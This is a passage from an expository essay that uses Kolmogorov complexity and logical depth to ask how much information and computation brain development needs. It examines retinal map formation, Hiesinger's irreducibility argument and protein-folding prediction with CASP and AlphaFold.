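The term K(E | G) is the extra information needed to describe the egg and womb to someone who already has the genome. The constant c covers the instructions for putting the pieces together and stopping at the right time.

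The proof relies on a hypothetical program that contains all of these descriptions, simulates the growth of the embryo, stops at a chosen moment and prints the brain's design. The shortest program that prints the design cannot be longer than this one. The inequality holds even if nobody writes or runs the program, but the proof assumes that a computer could in principle simulate the relevant physics.

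The formula can accommodate Novella's point that no brain exists before it interacts with its environment if E includes every outside influence up to a chosen moment, such as birth. A later moment would require a longer description of the environment.

The genome term is at most 539 million bytes, and perhaps only tens of millions if a stripped-down genome would suffice. It probably overstates the information the brain needs. *Information-theoretic neuro-correlates boost evolution of cognitive systems* (2015), a study of simulated creatures whose genomes encode their brains directly, notes that genome length is almost never the length of the shortest description, partly because duplicated genes lengthen the genome without changing what the brain does. Natural genomes contain similar excess length. Genome size varies about a thousandfold among flowering plants alone, according to *Mutational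 Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*. Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, adds that a sizeable part of a genome's information records "frozen accidents", evolutionary outcomes that could just as easily have been different.

Nobody has measured the term for the egg and womb. For a rough estimate, suppose that a sufficient description of the egg lists 20,000 kinds of molecule and uses 100 bits for the amount and approximate location of each. That comes to 250,000 bytes, far less than the genome holds. The number would be enormous if the exact position of every molecule mattered, but eggs differ in such details and still grow into people. The same issue arises in *A nonclassical symbolic theory of working memory, mental computations, and mental set*, a 2009 paper on modelling cognition. It puts the information in an untrained brain at megabytes because the genome has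 to encode it, then concedes that one may also have to count the procedure that translates the genes into a brain. The paper simply postulates that this procedure is short.

The physics term is small as well, since physicists can write the equations that govern atoms and molecules in very little space.

The size of the noise term depends on the goal. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* points out that random variation in gene activity and development produces differences that cannot be predicted from the genome. To reproduce a particular person's brain, the program would need a record of every chance event that affected that brain, which could be very long. To produce a healthy brain that need not match any particular person's, the program could use any typical sequence of chance events, and a few lines of code can generate numbers that look random. In the worm, it makes no difference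 which of the two cells becomes the anchor cell. Bennett applies the same idea to the history of the Earth, arguing that if predetermined, random-looking choices replaced all its accidents, the resulting complex objects would have very little Kolmogorov complexity.

Kurzweil mentioned only the genome. The other terms are probably small enough that his conclusion holds for a generic brain, but it does not hold for a copy of a particular brain.

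### Myers's seed and his processor

In his rejoinder, Myers argued that the genome is only the seed of a process in which later activities and interactions keep adding information, so measuring the genome cannot put an upper limit on the complexity of the result.

This is wrong when the description already includes the things that interact. In the row of cells above, the pattern grows longer and more intricate every round, but the rules, the starting cell and the number of rounds are enough to reproduce all of it. The same applies to proteins. RHEB's effect may be extremely hard to predict, but if its partners and the state of the cell also follow from the genome, the egg and the laws of physics, then their interactions do not lengthen the shortest description.

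Myers is right about information that enters from outside. Signals from the mother, chance events and sensory experience can all add it, so a limit that ignores them is invalid. His objection identifies the terms that Kurzweil omitted, but it does not rule out a limit set by the seed once those terms are included.

Myers used an analogy with software to explain the role of experience. He wrote that counting the transistors in an Intel processor does not show how little information it takes to create operating systems, computer games and Microsoft Word. A perfect emulator of the processor would not include the game Halo either. Someone would still have to supply the software, and there is no human operating system to buy.

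The analogy works well for an adult mind. An adult knows a language, a trade and thousands of faces, and none of this is in the genome. *A nonclassical symbolic theory of working memory, mental computations, and mental set* estimates that describing a brain would take megabytes at the start and terabytes after twenty years of learning. Using the genome to limit what an adult brain can contain would be the mistake Myers describes.

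But Kurzweil was talking about the design before learning. A processor does nothing useful until a programmer writes software for it, whereas a child acquires most of its "software" by growing up among people, using learning mechanisms that are part of the innate design. A child is more like a computer sold with a program that can write its own applications after watching how people work. The information in those applications would come partly from the people, but the size of the original program would still limit how much the manufacturer had to design. Myers's analogy therefore doesn't change the limit on innate design, though it does show that a builder must also find suitable experience for the machine to learn from.

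### The estimate from repeated modules

Kurzweil's second argument for a simple design was that the cerebellum and cortex are built from repeated modules. He said in the 2007 talk that the design of the cerebellum takes only "a few tens of thousands of bytes", because the genome in effect describes one module and adds an instruction to repeat it ten billion times with some random variation. By the time O'Keefe interviewed him in 2013, he had cut his estimate for the cortex from a billion modules to about 300 million. He said that each module had roughly 100 neurons and that all of them ran the same algorithm, which he acknowledged went against the spirit of much of neuroscience.

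His counts are unreliable. Three hundred million modules of 100 neurons would contain 30 billion neurons, while Ganapati's story gives the whole cortex 22 billion. The cerebellum's main output neurons, the Purkinje cells, number only in the tens of millions, so a module that includes one cannot occur ten billion times. But these mistakes hardly affect the length of the description, because it takes about 33 bits to specify ten billion repetitions and about 25 to specify thirty million.

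The differences between copies matter much more. If each of n modules needs d bits of its own, the total is roughly

bits for one module + log₂ n + n × d.

Specifying one byte of individual detail for each of 300 million modules would take 300 million bytes, six times Kurzweil's figure of 50 million for the entire genome. That smaller figure would allow at most 1.3 bits of separately specified detail per module on average, even if the genome did nothing else. Using all 775 million bytes would raise this to about 21 bits, still too few to pick out one neuron from all those in the brain.

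Myers and Novella, in his post for The NESS, were both right that the copies differ, but Myers added that the differences "are not specified in the genome". If so, the genome needs no extra information for them, and they must come from a shared rule, chance or experience. In the primary visual cortex, for example, a rule that connects neighbouring neurons to neighbouring parts of the visual field could give every patch different connections without listing them.

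Repetition is therefore weak independent evidence for a short design. Seeing similar modules under a microscope does not show how much innate detail distinguishes them. The best reason to think there is very little is the size of the genome, which was Kurzweil's first argument. His figure for the cerebellum also assumes that the neurons are already available. A few tens of thousands of bytes might describe how to arrange four types of neuron if a programmer already had working models of them, but describing how to grow those neurons from an egg would take far more.

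### Short programs that take too long to run

Kolmogorov complexity does not account for running time. Bennett's logical depth measures the computation needed to produce an object from a description close to the shortest possible. An object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps could be shortened by at least s bits.

A million zeros have little depth, because a short program prints them almost at once. A million coin tosses also have little depth. No short program exists for them, but a program that contains the list can print it quickly. Bennett thinks the second million digits of pi could be deep, though nobody has proved it. A short program can compute pi, throw away the first million digits and print the next million, but this takes much more work than printing digits the program already contains.

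The program used to prove the limit on innate design is short but far too slow to run. Simulations of molecules usually advance in steps of about a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second. Following every atom of a growing foetus for nine months in such steps would take at least 10⁴⁸ updates. A computer that made 10¹⁸ updates a second would need more than 10²² years, and the universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old.

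A faster program would have to leave things out. It might replace the atoms of RHEB with two numbers for the strength of its effects, or replace thousands of molecules with a rule about when a cell divides. These summaries all follow in principle from the genome, the egg and the laws of physics, but somebody has to discover them through experiments or very large computations, and writing them into the program makes it longer. At the other extreme, a program that contained the whole list of connections could print the wiring with hardly any computation, but it would be 450 trillion bytes long. Programs that people could run lie somewhere between these extremes, and the size of the genome does not show where.

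Myers was right that a small genome does not make development easy to reproduce. The interactions between proteins and cells may add little to the shortest description of a brain, but they can add an immense amount of computation. He was wrong to call this a gain in information that exceeds Kurzweil's limit.

Nobody knows how much of that computation is unavoidable, and nine months of growth do not prove that it is a large amount. Bennett observes that even very old rocks are not deep if a computer could quickly reproduce their ageing. He also shows that copying an object adds little depth, so if Kurzweil is right about repeated modules, most of the computation would go into growing the first one. But the theory offers no general test for depth, because nobody can prove that an object is shallow, and proving that one is deep can take exponential effort. Biologists therefore have to look for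 shortcuts one process at a time.

### What follows for artificial minds

The limit on the brain's design also applies to intelligence in general. If a program for one kind of human-level learner fits into a given number of bytes, the shortest program for a human-level learner can be no longer than that. On the assumptions above, a program of less than a gigabyte could develop human abilities, given enough computing time and the right experience. This is a good answer to the claim Kurzweil was addressing, that an artificial brain would need trillions of lines of code. It also shows that engineers need not specify a hundred trillion connections by hand.

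We cannot tell from the argument how long the program would take to run, how much experience it would need, whether anyone could understand it or how to find it. There are about 2^200,000,000 different files of 25 million bytes, and almost all of them do nothing useful. Evolution found a working genome only after an enormous search, and the size of that search matters when using the genome to forecast how soon people will build an artificial mind.

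## Nerve wiring from eye to brain, and the claim that brains must be grown

The wiring of the eye to the brain is among the best-understood developmental processes, which makes it a good place to look for shortcuts. Biologists have experimented on it since the 1940s, first through surgery and later by altering genes.

The retina's output neurons, the ganglion cells, send their axons to the brain through the optic nerve, which in humans contains more than a million axons. Some go to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps control head and eye movements. Its counterpart in fish, frogs and birds is the optic tectum. Neighbouring ganglion cells connect to neighbouring places in the colliculus, which therefore contains a map of the retina. Axons from the side of the retina nearest the nose go to the back of the colliculus, and those from the side nearest the temple go to the front.

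### Sperry's frogs

Biologists used to think that an embryo's nervous system began as a more or less random network, which experience then shaped. Roger Sperry of the California Institute of Technology challenged this view with surgery on fish and amphibians, whose optic nerves regrow after a cut. In experiments he described in 1957, the surgeon cut a frog's optic nerves where they cross and joined each one to the wrong side of the brain. Afterwards, when a fly moved on the frog's left, the frog struck at the corresponding point on its right, and it never learned to correct the error. The fibres tangled badly as they regrew, yet they restored the brain's map of the visual field in its usual order. Learning cannot explain this, because the restored map made the frog miss.

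Sperry concluded that the fibres differ chemically according to where in the retina they start, and that cells in the brain carry matching labels. A frog has about 25,000 optic fibres, but two substances are enough to label them all if the amount of one varies from the front of the retina to the back and the amount of the other varies from top to bottom. The two amounts together identify each point, as latitude and longitude do on a map. Sperry (1963), in *Chemoaffinity in the Orderly Growth of Nerve Fiber Patterns and Connections*, developed this into what biologists call the chemoaffinity hypothesis.

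Other researchers rotated the eyes of embryos before the eyes worked, and these animals also had inverted vision, so their sense of visual direction was evidently built in. But Sperry overestimated how fixed it is. According to *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry*, frogs can eventually correct their wiring, and tadpoles with a rotated eye can realign the connections that coordinate their two eyes.

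### Two gradients and a branch

Sperry did not know what the labels were. *Visual Map Development* (Feldheim and O'Leary, 2010) recounts how others found them. In the 1980s Friedrich Bonhoeffer's group laid down alternating stripes of membrane from the front and back of the chick tectum and let retinal axons grow across them. Axons from the temple side of the retina avoided the stripes from the back of the tectum, while axons from the nose side showed no preference. So the labels worked at least partly by repulsion. In the mid-1990s two groups identified the repellents as ephrin-A2 and ephrin-A5, proteins on the surface of tectal cells that axons detect with EphA receptors.

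Ephrin-A, which repels axons, increases from the front of the target to the back, and EphA receptors increase from the nose side of the retina to the temple side. Axons from the temple side are therefore the most sensitive to ephrin-A and settle at the front, where there is least of it.

In frogs and fish, the growing tip of the axon goes straight to its destination. In mice and chicks it overshoots, sometimes by millimetres, and the axon later sprouts side branches, most of them near the right place. A single repellent cannot explain this, because branches would be most common too far forward, where repulsion is weakest. Feldheim and O'Leary favour a model with two opposing gradients. The target also carries EphA, mostly at the front, and the axons also carry ephrin-A, mostly those from the nose side. Contact between the two proteins can send a signal into either cell, and both signals suppress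 branching.

A simplified calculation shows how this marks a position. Let x be the distance towards the back of the colliculus, in suitable units. Suppose that ephrin-A rises as eˣ and EphA falls as e⁻ˣ. An axon with an amount a of EphA and an amount b of ephrin-A then experiences a total inhibition of

a·eˣ + b·e⁻ˣ,

which is lowest at x = ½ ln(b/a). An axon from the temple side has a large a and a small b, so its branches form near the front. An axon from the nose side has the reverse and branches near the back. A similar system, with ephrin-B and EphB, steers the branches sideways to the other coordinate. Over the following days the axon loses the part that overshot and most of the misplaced branches.

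Genes supply the proteins and the control regions that make cells produce more or less of them. A cell's position in the tissue determines how much of each protein it makes, and an axon finds its place by touching the cells it passes.

### A map that split in two

In this calculation, each axon finds its place independently. Brown, Yates and colleagues (2000), in *Topographic Mapping from the Retina to the Midbrain*, tested whether real axons do so. They inserted the gene for EphA3, a receptor that mouse ganglion cells do not normally make, into Islet2, a gene active in about half of those cells. The Islet2 cells are scattered across the whole retina, so cells with extra receptor sat next to cells with the normal amount.

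Brown and colleagues correctly predicted that dye injected at one point in the retina would now label two places in the colliculus, that two copies of the inserted gene would push those places further apart than one copy, and that the gap would shrink towards the temple side of the retina, where cells already have plenty of receptor. For cells on the nose side, the extra receptor moved the endings forward by 18% of the colliculus's length with one copy and by 39% with two. With one copy, the two maps merged for roughly the last quarter of the retina on the temple side.

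The cells without extra receptor behaved less predictably. In mice with two copies, they occupied mainly the back half of the colliculus, while the cells with EphA3 took the front half. The cells without extra receptor could have formed a map of the usual size, since their receptors and the colliculus were normal. The most likely reason they didn't is that axons compete for space.

To see how competition changes the outcome, suppose that each site can hold one axon and that repulsion equals the axon's receptor level times the site's ephrin level. Two axons have receptor levels of 3 and 1, and two sites have ephrin levels of 1 and 2. If the axon with more receptor takes the site with less ephrin, total repulsion is 3×1 + 1×2 = 5. If it takes the other site, the total is 3×2 + 1×1 = 7. Whenever the axon with more receptor is at the site with more ephrin, swapping the two axons lowers the total,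 so the axons end up sorted by receptor level. An axon whose receptor level has not changed must therefore move to a site with more ephrin if the levels of enough other axons rise above its own.

Real axons do not sort by rank alone. All mouse ganglion cells carry another receptor, EphA4, in equal amounts. Feldheim and O'Leary report that when experimenters removed it from the mice with EphA3, the two maps moved further apart. Removing EphA4 left the ranking unchanged but increased the ratio between receptor levels. The experimenters had predicted this result from the idea that relative levels matter.

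Every ganglion cell in these mice has the same DNA, including the inserted gene. Half of them use it, and the other half change their connections because of what their neighbours do. In this sense, wiring emerges from development and is not written in the genome.

Willshaw and Gale (2023), in *Reanalysis of EphA3 Knock-In Double Maps in Mouse*, reproduced the split in a computer model with 10,000 retinal cells and 10,000 collicular cells. The model adds and deletes contacts at random to reduce a total score, which combines receptor level times ephrin level, a preference for keeping neighbours together, and competition for space. As Willshaw and Gale increased the extra receptor, a single map turned smoothly into a double one. A run took 500 million steps, whereas simulating the molecules in femtosecond steps over the roughly two weeks a mouse takes to build this map would require about 10²¹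 steps, each updating every atom.

So this part of brain development does have a large shortcut. The model represents EphA3 as a number and ignores how it folds, which counts against Myers's claim that a simulation must include each protein in complete detail. But biologists needed decades of experiments to learn which numbers to include. The model also cannot predict exactly what map a particular mouse will have. Willshaw and Gale found that the size and location of the duplicated part varied considerably even among mice with the same number of copies. They think the amount of working EphA3 varies across the retina, so predicting one mouse's map would require measurements from that mouse.

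### Activity before sight, and after it

The gradients produce only a rough map, and electrical activity refines it. Before the eyes open, neighbouring ganglion cells fire together in bursts that spread across the retina. These retinal waves occur about once a minute, according to *On the Role of LGN/V1 Spontaneous Activity as an Innate Learning Pattern*. In mice they continue from the first days after birth until the eyes open at about two weeks (*Spontaneous Afferent Activity Carves Olfactory Circuits*). Cells that fire together are usually close together, so the timing of the bursts contains information about position. A plausible but unproven mechanism is that a target cell strengthens inputs that are active together and weakens those that are active alone.

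Feldheim and O'Leary describe what happens to mice that lack one or both sources of information. If the waves are abnormal, the map keeps its overall layout but becomes blurred. If the mice have normal waves but lack three ephrin-A proteins, the map breaks into patches, because groups of neighbouring axons stay together but settle in the wrong places. If they lack ephrin-A2 and ephrin-A5 and also have abnormal waves, almost no order remains along the front-to-back axis. The gradients mainly determine where axons go, and the waves keep neighbours together.

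Activity can also adapt one part of the brain to a change in another. The visual cortex sends its own fibres to the colliculus, where they line up with the map from the retina. In the mice with EphA3, the cortex has a single map and the colliculus has two. The cortical fibres split and match both, but only if the retinal waves are normal. The cortex evolved a rule that connects cells with similar activity. That rule works even when a mutation it cannot have evolved for makes the retinal map abnormal.

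The same kind of rule separates the inputs from the two eyes. In many mammals, axons from both eyes first overlap in the thalamus, a relay on the way to the cortex, then sort into separate zones. Feller (2009) explains in *Retinal waves are likely to instruct the formation of eye-specific retinogeniculate projections* that disrupting the waves prevents this sorting. Even a third eye transplanted onto a tadpole can compete for space in the tectum, where its axons and those of a normal eye form alternating stripes. *Primary sensory map formations reflect unique needs and molecular cues* reports that the stripes appear only if activity differs between the eyes. Frogs do not naturally have three eyes, so the stripes are a by-product of rules that evolved for other purposes.

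After the eyes open, light takes over from the waves. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed one eye shut in young kittens for several weeks or months. When they reopened it, very few neurons in the visual cortex responded to that eye, although the eye itself was healthy. Closing an adult cat's eye had no comparable effect. When they closed both eyes of a kitten, many neurons still responded to each, so disuse alone could not explain the loss. The open eye had taken over connections that the closed eye would otherwise have kept. A kitten's genes provide the competing axons and the early period in which they can rearrange, but which eye loses connections depends on which one is closed.

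The waves make it hard to separate growth from learning. Genes build the cells that produce them, but the refinement works much like training on patterns that the retina generates. *Rules for Shaping Neural Connections in the Developing Brain* suggests that the waves evolved as a substitute for sight in animals that develop inside an egg or womb. *Interneuron and glial mechanisms underlying V1 orientation map dynamics*, a 2026 review, describes experiments that surgically redirected retinal axons into the hearing pathway. The auditory cortex then developed groups of cells tuned to the orientation of lines, as the visual cortex normally does. At least some of the cortex's structure therefore depends on the signals it receives.

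### Hiesinger's argument

The neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger of the Free University of Berlin makes the strongest general argument from cases like these in *The Self-Assembling Brain* (Princeton University Press, 2021). He asks what information an intelligent network needs and how the network gets it. Like Kurzweil, he holds that the genome specifies a process of growth and not the finished wiring, but he stresses that each stage uses what earlier stages produced. Retinal waves need a retina, for example, and the separation of the two eyes' axons needs both the waves and a rough map. The notes to his interview on the podcast Brain Inspired, *BI 124 Peter Robin Hiesinger*, summarise the idea as a growth process that "unfolds information via time and energy".

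Hiesinger concludes that nobody can work out the wiring from the genome without running the developmental process, and that there may be no shortcut to a brain. This does not conflict with the limit on description length, since a short program can take enormous computation to run.

His model for such a process is Rule 110, a cellular automaton. It consists of a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at the same time. A cell that is 0 takes the value of its right-hand neighbour. A cell that is 1 stays 1 unless both of its neighbours are also 1, in which case it becomes 0. A single 1 in a row of 0s spreads to the left like this:

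1 → 11 → 111 → 1101 → 11111 → 110001 → 1110011 → 11010111

Over many more steps, irregular structures move across a regular background and collide. In work published in 2004, Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110, given a suitable starting row, can perform any computation a computer can. So no general method can determine, for every starting row, whether a given pattern will ever appear.

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome with much less computation than the process itself uses. The idea is close to Bedau's weak emergence, where simulation is the only way to derive the result. Rule 110 is very probably irreducible. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed in 2006 that predicting it is as hard as any problem computers can solve in a number of steps that grows only moderately with the problem's size. A fast general shortcut for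 Rule 110 would speed up the solution of all those problems, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

### Is growth like Rule 110?

A simple rule that produces a complicated pattern may still have a shortcut. In Rule 90, another automaton, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. Starting from a single 1, the rule produces an intricate pattern of nested triangles. Yet anyone can work out a cell's value 1,024 steps ahead from two cells, the ones 1,024 places to its left and right. The cell will be 1 if exactly one of them is 1 now.

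Nobody has proved that brain development resembles Rule 110 in this respect rather than Rule 90, and the retinal map offers some evidence each way. Brown and colleagues correctly predicted most of what their mutation would do before they saw the new maps. They had to grow the mice to discover that the unmodified cells would move as well, which supports Hiesinger. But once biologists understood the competition, they could predict the effect of removing EphA4. If development were irreducible, such understanding would never save much computation, and here it saved a great deal. However, the map is one of the simplest pieces of wiring in the brain, and other parts may be far less predictable.

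In *The Genomic Code* (2024), Kevin Mitchell, a geneticist at Trinity College Dublin, and Nick Cheney, a computer scientist at the University of Vermont, instead compare the genome to part of an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it. Its encoder passes an image, such as a picture of a horse, through smaller and smaller layers until only a short list of numbers remains. Its decoder turns the list back into an image. A variational autoencoder draws the numbers at random from learned ranges, so the decoder can produce new horses that resemble the old ones without matching any of them. The compressed numbers and the decoder together form a generative model of horses.

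In Mitchell and Cheney's analogy, evolution is the encoder, the genome is the compressed list and development is the decoder. They prefer this to calling the genome a blueprint or a program, because both words suggest that specific parts of the DNA correspond to specific parts of the body or steps in building it. They cite Hiesinger's book for the view that the genome holds information about a process, but add that even this information is indirect. Most traits depend on many genes, and most genes affect many traits. Together, the genes make some developmental outcomes much more likely than others.

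The analogy has limits, most of which Mitchell and Cheney point out. An artificial decoder exists before it receives its numbers, whereas an embryo builds its decoder as it develops, since each new type of cell reads the genome differently. Much of development also depends on physical processes, such as protein folding and tissue mechanics, that the genome does not have to specify. Growing artificial organisms in software would require a virtual physics to play the same role.

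Their account draws attention to a feature of development that makes shortcuts more likely, though it does not show that they exist. Development tolerates noise and most mutations. Many slightly different genomes and eggs lead to a working animal of the same kind. Evolution depends on this, because natural selection could not improve a body plan if every small change scrambled it. If many details can vary without much effect on the result, a model can probably leave many of them out and still predict a typical brain, though not a particular one.

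### From "no shortcut" to "no other way"

Even if Hiesinger is right that nobody can predict a brain from its genome without going through the equivalent of growth, several ways to obtain an artificial mind would remain.

A computer could run the process. Irreducibility rules out skipping steps, but the steps need not happen in living tissue or at its speed. *Neural networks grown and self-organized by noise* describes software that grows a layered network from a single cell, with connections modelled on those of the early visual system.

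Brain emulation would avoid the problem too, because the scanned person's own development would already have done the irreducible work.

More importantly, a different process might produce a different system with similar abilities. No known formula gives the final weights of an artificial network, so engineers have to run the training to find them. But if they start again from different random weights, they usually get a network that performs about as well with quite different final weights. The exact result of a process may therefore be irreducible even when many other results would provide the same ability. Similarly, Cook's proof means that Rule 110 and an ordinary computer can perform the same calculations by completely different steps.

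Showing that intelligence must be grown requires showing that only growth can produce networks with the necessary abilities. Hiesinger argues this from the amount of information a brain contains before it learns. According to the podcast notes, he contrasts brains with deep learning networks, which start with very little information in their connections and acquire almost all of it through training. He thinks anything close to human-like intelligence will need artificial networks that evolve and grow. TechTalks' *What AI researchers can learn from the self-assembling brain* (2021) reports his complaint that AI researchers have paid too little attention to how the brain makes itself.

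Sperry's frogs support the first part of this. A frog can aim at a fly without lessons because development has already connected its eyes to its brain in a useful order, and an untrained network with random weights has nothing comparable. But training can also supply that kind of information. Mitchell and Cheney note that an animal inherits a compressed model from its ancestors, while a machine-learning model normally starts from random weights. However, developers often copy the weights of a trained network and continue from there, so the new network starts with everything the old one learned, without any growth. Developers can also train a small network to generate the connections of a larger one, as Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues did for memory tasks in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026).

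Growth may still be a better way to get some of that information. It might require less data, or produce human traits that training on human text and images would miss. These are reasons to try it, and they would also be reasons to doubt other methods if trained networks kept failing at something grown ones could do. Irreducibility alone gives no reason to expect such a failure.

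## Predicting how proteins fold

The map from eye to brain has a shortcut, but the map is a small part of development, and few people outside neuroscience had called it impossible to compute. By the end of 2020 a neural network could predict the folded shapes of most single proteins, a problem that people had for decades called impossible to compute. Myers relied on that view in 2010 when he called folding an essential first step towards a simulated brain.

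### Why folding looked hopeless

A protein chain can bend at each of its amino acids, which are called residues once they are in a chain. Levinthal (1969), in *How to Fold Graciously*, considered a chain of 150 residues. Two angles at each residue largely fix the chain's direction there. If each angle can take ten values, a residue has 100 possible arrangements and the chain has 100¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁰⁰. Real proteins fold in a few seconds, and Levinthal estimated that a chain could try at most about 10⁸ arrangements in that time.

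A random search would take too long even with a more cautious count of the possible arrangements. Ivankov and Finkelstein (2020), in *Solution of Levinthal’s Paradox and a Physical Theory of Protein Folding Times*, assume only two arrangements per residue in a chain of 100 and a trillionth of a second to try each combination, but the search still takes tens of billions of years. Karplus (1997) uses a larger count for a chain of the same length and gets 10⁵² years.

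This became known as Levinthal's paradox, although Levinthal offered a solution in the same talk. He thought that nearby residues quickly form stable local structures, which then guide the rest of the chain. Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi (1992), in *Levinthal's paradox*, showed mathematically that a small amount of guidance is enough.

A simplified calculation shows how much an energy preference for the right arrangement can shorten the search. Suppose that each of 100 residues has one right arrangement and two wrong ones, and that the chain tries a new combination every hundred-billionth of a second. If all three arrangements are equally likely, the whole chain is right once in 3¹⁰⁰ tries, which takes about 10²⁹ years. Now suppose that each wrong arrangement has 2kT more energy than the right one, where kT is the typical energy of thermal motion, which makes it about seven times less likely.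 Each residue is then right 79% of the time, the whole chain is right about once in 25 billion tries, and the search takes a quarter of a second.

Real residues are not independent in this way. Ivankov and Finkelstein argue that the folded part grows from a small nucleus, much as a crystal does, so the chain gains some stability before it has lost all its freedom to move. On either account, the number of possible shapes is a poor guide to how long folding takes.

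A second reason for pessimism came from computer science. In a popular simplified model, a protein is a string of 0s and 1s laid out on a square grid, with 1s for the residues that avoid water. A fold scores one point for each pair of 1s that are neighbours on the grid but not in the string. The string 1001 scores nothing when it is straight, but scores one if it bends into a square, because its two 1s become neighbours. In 1998 Crescenzi, Goldman and colleagues proved in *On the Complexity of Protein Folding* that finding the best fold in this model is NP-complete. A fast method for folding every string would therefore also provide fast methods for a huge family of other problems, such as finding a route that visits every point in a network exactly once. Most computer scientists think no such method exists.

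Crescenzi and colleagues called their result a more compelling restatement of Levinthal's paradox. It is more compelling in one respect, because it suggests that no cleverer method will always work, whereas Levinthal's number rules out only the method of trying every shape.

### Why the hardness proofs don't settle it

The result concerns methods that must always work. Its proof uses specially constructed strings whose best folds encode the solutions to route-finding puzzles. It doesn't show that the proteins in living things are among the hard cases, and there is a good reason to think most are not.

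If finding the best fold of some sequence takes an astronomical number of steps, the molecule can't find it quickly either. A cell cannot use a protein that fails to settle into a working shape, so natural selection tends to remove such sequences. Levinthal had already suggested that a random chain of 150 amino acids would probably not need to have a unique fold. Ivankov and Finkelstein accept that the general problem is NP-hard, but conclude that chains of up to about 500 residues can find their fold in a reasonable time if they fold by growing from a nucleus. *The Role of Chemistry Across Disciplines From Humanities to Life Sciences*, a 2026 review, considers whether machine learning's success at folding could mean that all problems of this kind are actually easy, but favors the simpler explanation that real folding is probably not NP-complete.

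Yudkowsky has used the same point to argue that AI's success with protein folding was essentially predictable. According to *A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic*, he reasons that evolution kept finding sequences that fold reliably, so the physics must be fairly well behaved, and a machine with enough data and computing power should be able to learn the relation between sequence and shape. The first inference is sound, but the second needs more support. A molecule could fold in a millisecond even if a computer couldn't simulate the folding efficiently or learn to predict the shape without simulating it.

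Simulating a protein's movements took an enormous amount of computer time. Fraenkel, who published an early NP-completeness proof for folding in 1993, cited a figure from 1988 of about 150 hours on a mainframe to simulate one nanosecond. At that speed, one millisecond would have taken about 17,000 years. Simulations of every atom first reached a millisecond in 2010, the year of Myers's post, and many proteins take longer than that to fold. So Myers had a reasonable case if the only way to find a protein's shape was to compute its movements.

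### CASP's blind test

Biologists can measure a protein's shape in the laboratory, for example by scattering X-rays off a crystal of it, but this can take months or years. Predicting the shape from the sequence would be much quicker. To find out whether anyone could do it, John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, in 1994. Every two years, laboratories that have measured a new structure, or are about to, give CASP the sequence but hold back the result so that nobody can tune a method to it. Research groups submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the measurements.

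CASP's main score for single proteins is GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. Assessors superimpose the predicted backbone on the measured one, calculate the percentage of residues that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions, and average the four percentages. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring carbon atoms in a protein are about 1.5 ångströms apart. A prediction with 60%, 80%, 95% and 100% of its residues within those distances scores about 84. Above roughly 90, the remaining differences may come as much from errors in the measurement as from errors in the prediction.

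### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2, from the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind, begins by searching databases for related proteins in other species and lining up their sequences, which contain indirect information about the protein's shape. Suppose that two residues far apart in the chain touch in the folded protein, one positively charged and the other negatively charged. If a mutation reverses one charge, the two residues will repel each other, and selection will favour a second mutation that reverses the other charge. Across many species, the two positions therefore tend to change together. Such a correlation suggests that two positions touch, but a chain of indirect contacts can also produce it.

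The network keeps two sets of numbers, one for the aligned sequences and one for the pairs of residues. For RHEB, the protein of 184 residues that Myers used as an example, the second set is a table with 33,856 entries. Dozens of layers update both sets in turn using attention, an operation that calculates how much each entry should draw on the others. Some layers work on three residues at a time, because distances must be geometrically consistent. If residue A is 5 ångströms from B and B is 6 from C, then A and C are at most 11 apart.

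A final part, the structure module, converts these numbers into a shape. It treats each residue as a small rigid piece with a position and an orientation, moves and rotates all the pieces over several rounds, and adds the side chains. AlphaFold 2 then repeats the whole calculation a few times, feeding each result back in at the start. It also estimates how accurate each part of the predicted structure is. DeepMind trained the network on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive where biologists had been depositing their measurements since the 1970s.

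None of this computation simulates the motion of a folding chain. Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) studied three later networks of this general type, ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1. They ran each network on a protein that forms a helix, replaced some of the network's internal numbers with those from a run on a protein that forms a hairpin, and checked whether the predicted shape became a hairpin. In the early layers, they could produce a hairpin by replacing the numbers for the sequence, but in the later layers they had to replace the numbers for pairs of residues. This order reflects how the network processes information, and there is no reason to expect a molecule in water to follow it.

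### Results from 2020 to 2026

The hardest category in CASP used to be proteins with no similar structure in the archive. Between 2006 and 2016, the best group's median score in this category never got much above 40. The first AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached 87 in 2020. Across all targets, AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4. The Decoder reports that AlphaFold 2 matched the accuracy of experiments for 70 of the nearly 100 sequences.

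Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, review the 2024 CASP round, for which 110 research groups sent in more than 128,000 submissions. They found almost no improvement on 2022 for single proteins, which they think is because most predictions already match experiment to within experimental error. Most of the weaker results were for proteins of more than 500 residues. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that the predictors found the overall fold of every target.

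Many proteins work only in combination with others, and versions of AlphaFold adapted for such complexes caused another large jump in accuracy in 2022. CASP scores predictions of complexes from 0 to 1, based partly on how accurately they predict the contacts between components. In 2024 the best predictions had a median score of about 0.8, which Kryshtafovych and colleagues think is still short of experimental accuracy. AlphaFold 3, released that year, also predicts how proteins bind DNA, RNA and small molecules, but it improved only modestly on AlphaFold 2 for proteins.

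Complexes of an antibody and its target remain especially difficult to predict. The two molecules have not evolved together over millions of years, so related sequences provide no clues about where they touch. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* found more than 30% of the complexes in the 2024 round highly challenging, especially antibody complexes, and each group got only about a quarter of these right. One group did better on antibodies by combining AlphaFold with an older physics-based method, but it still failed on three of the eight targets.

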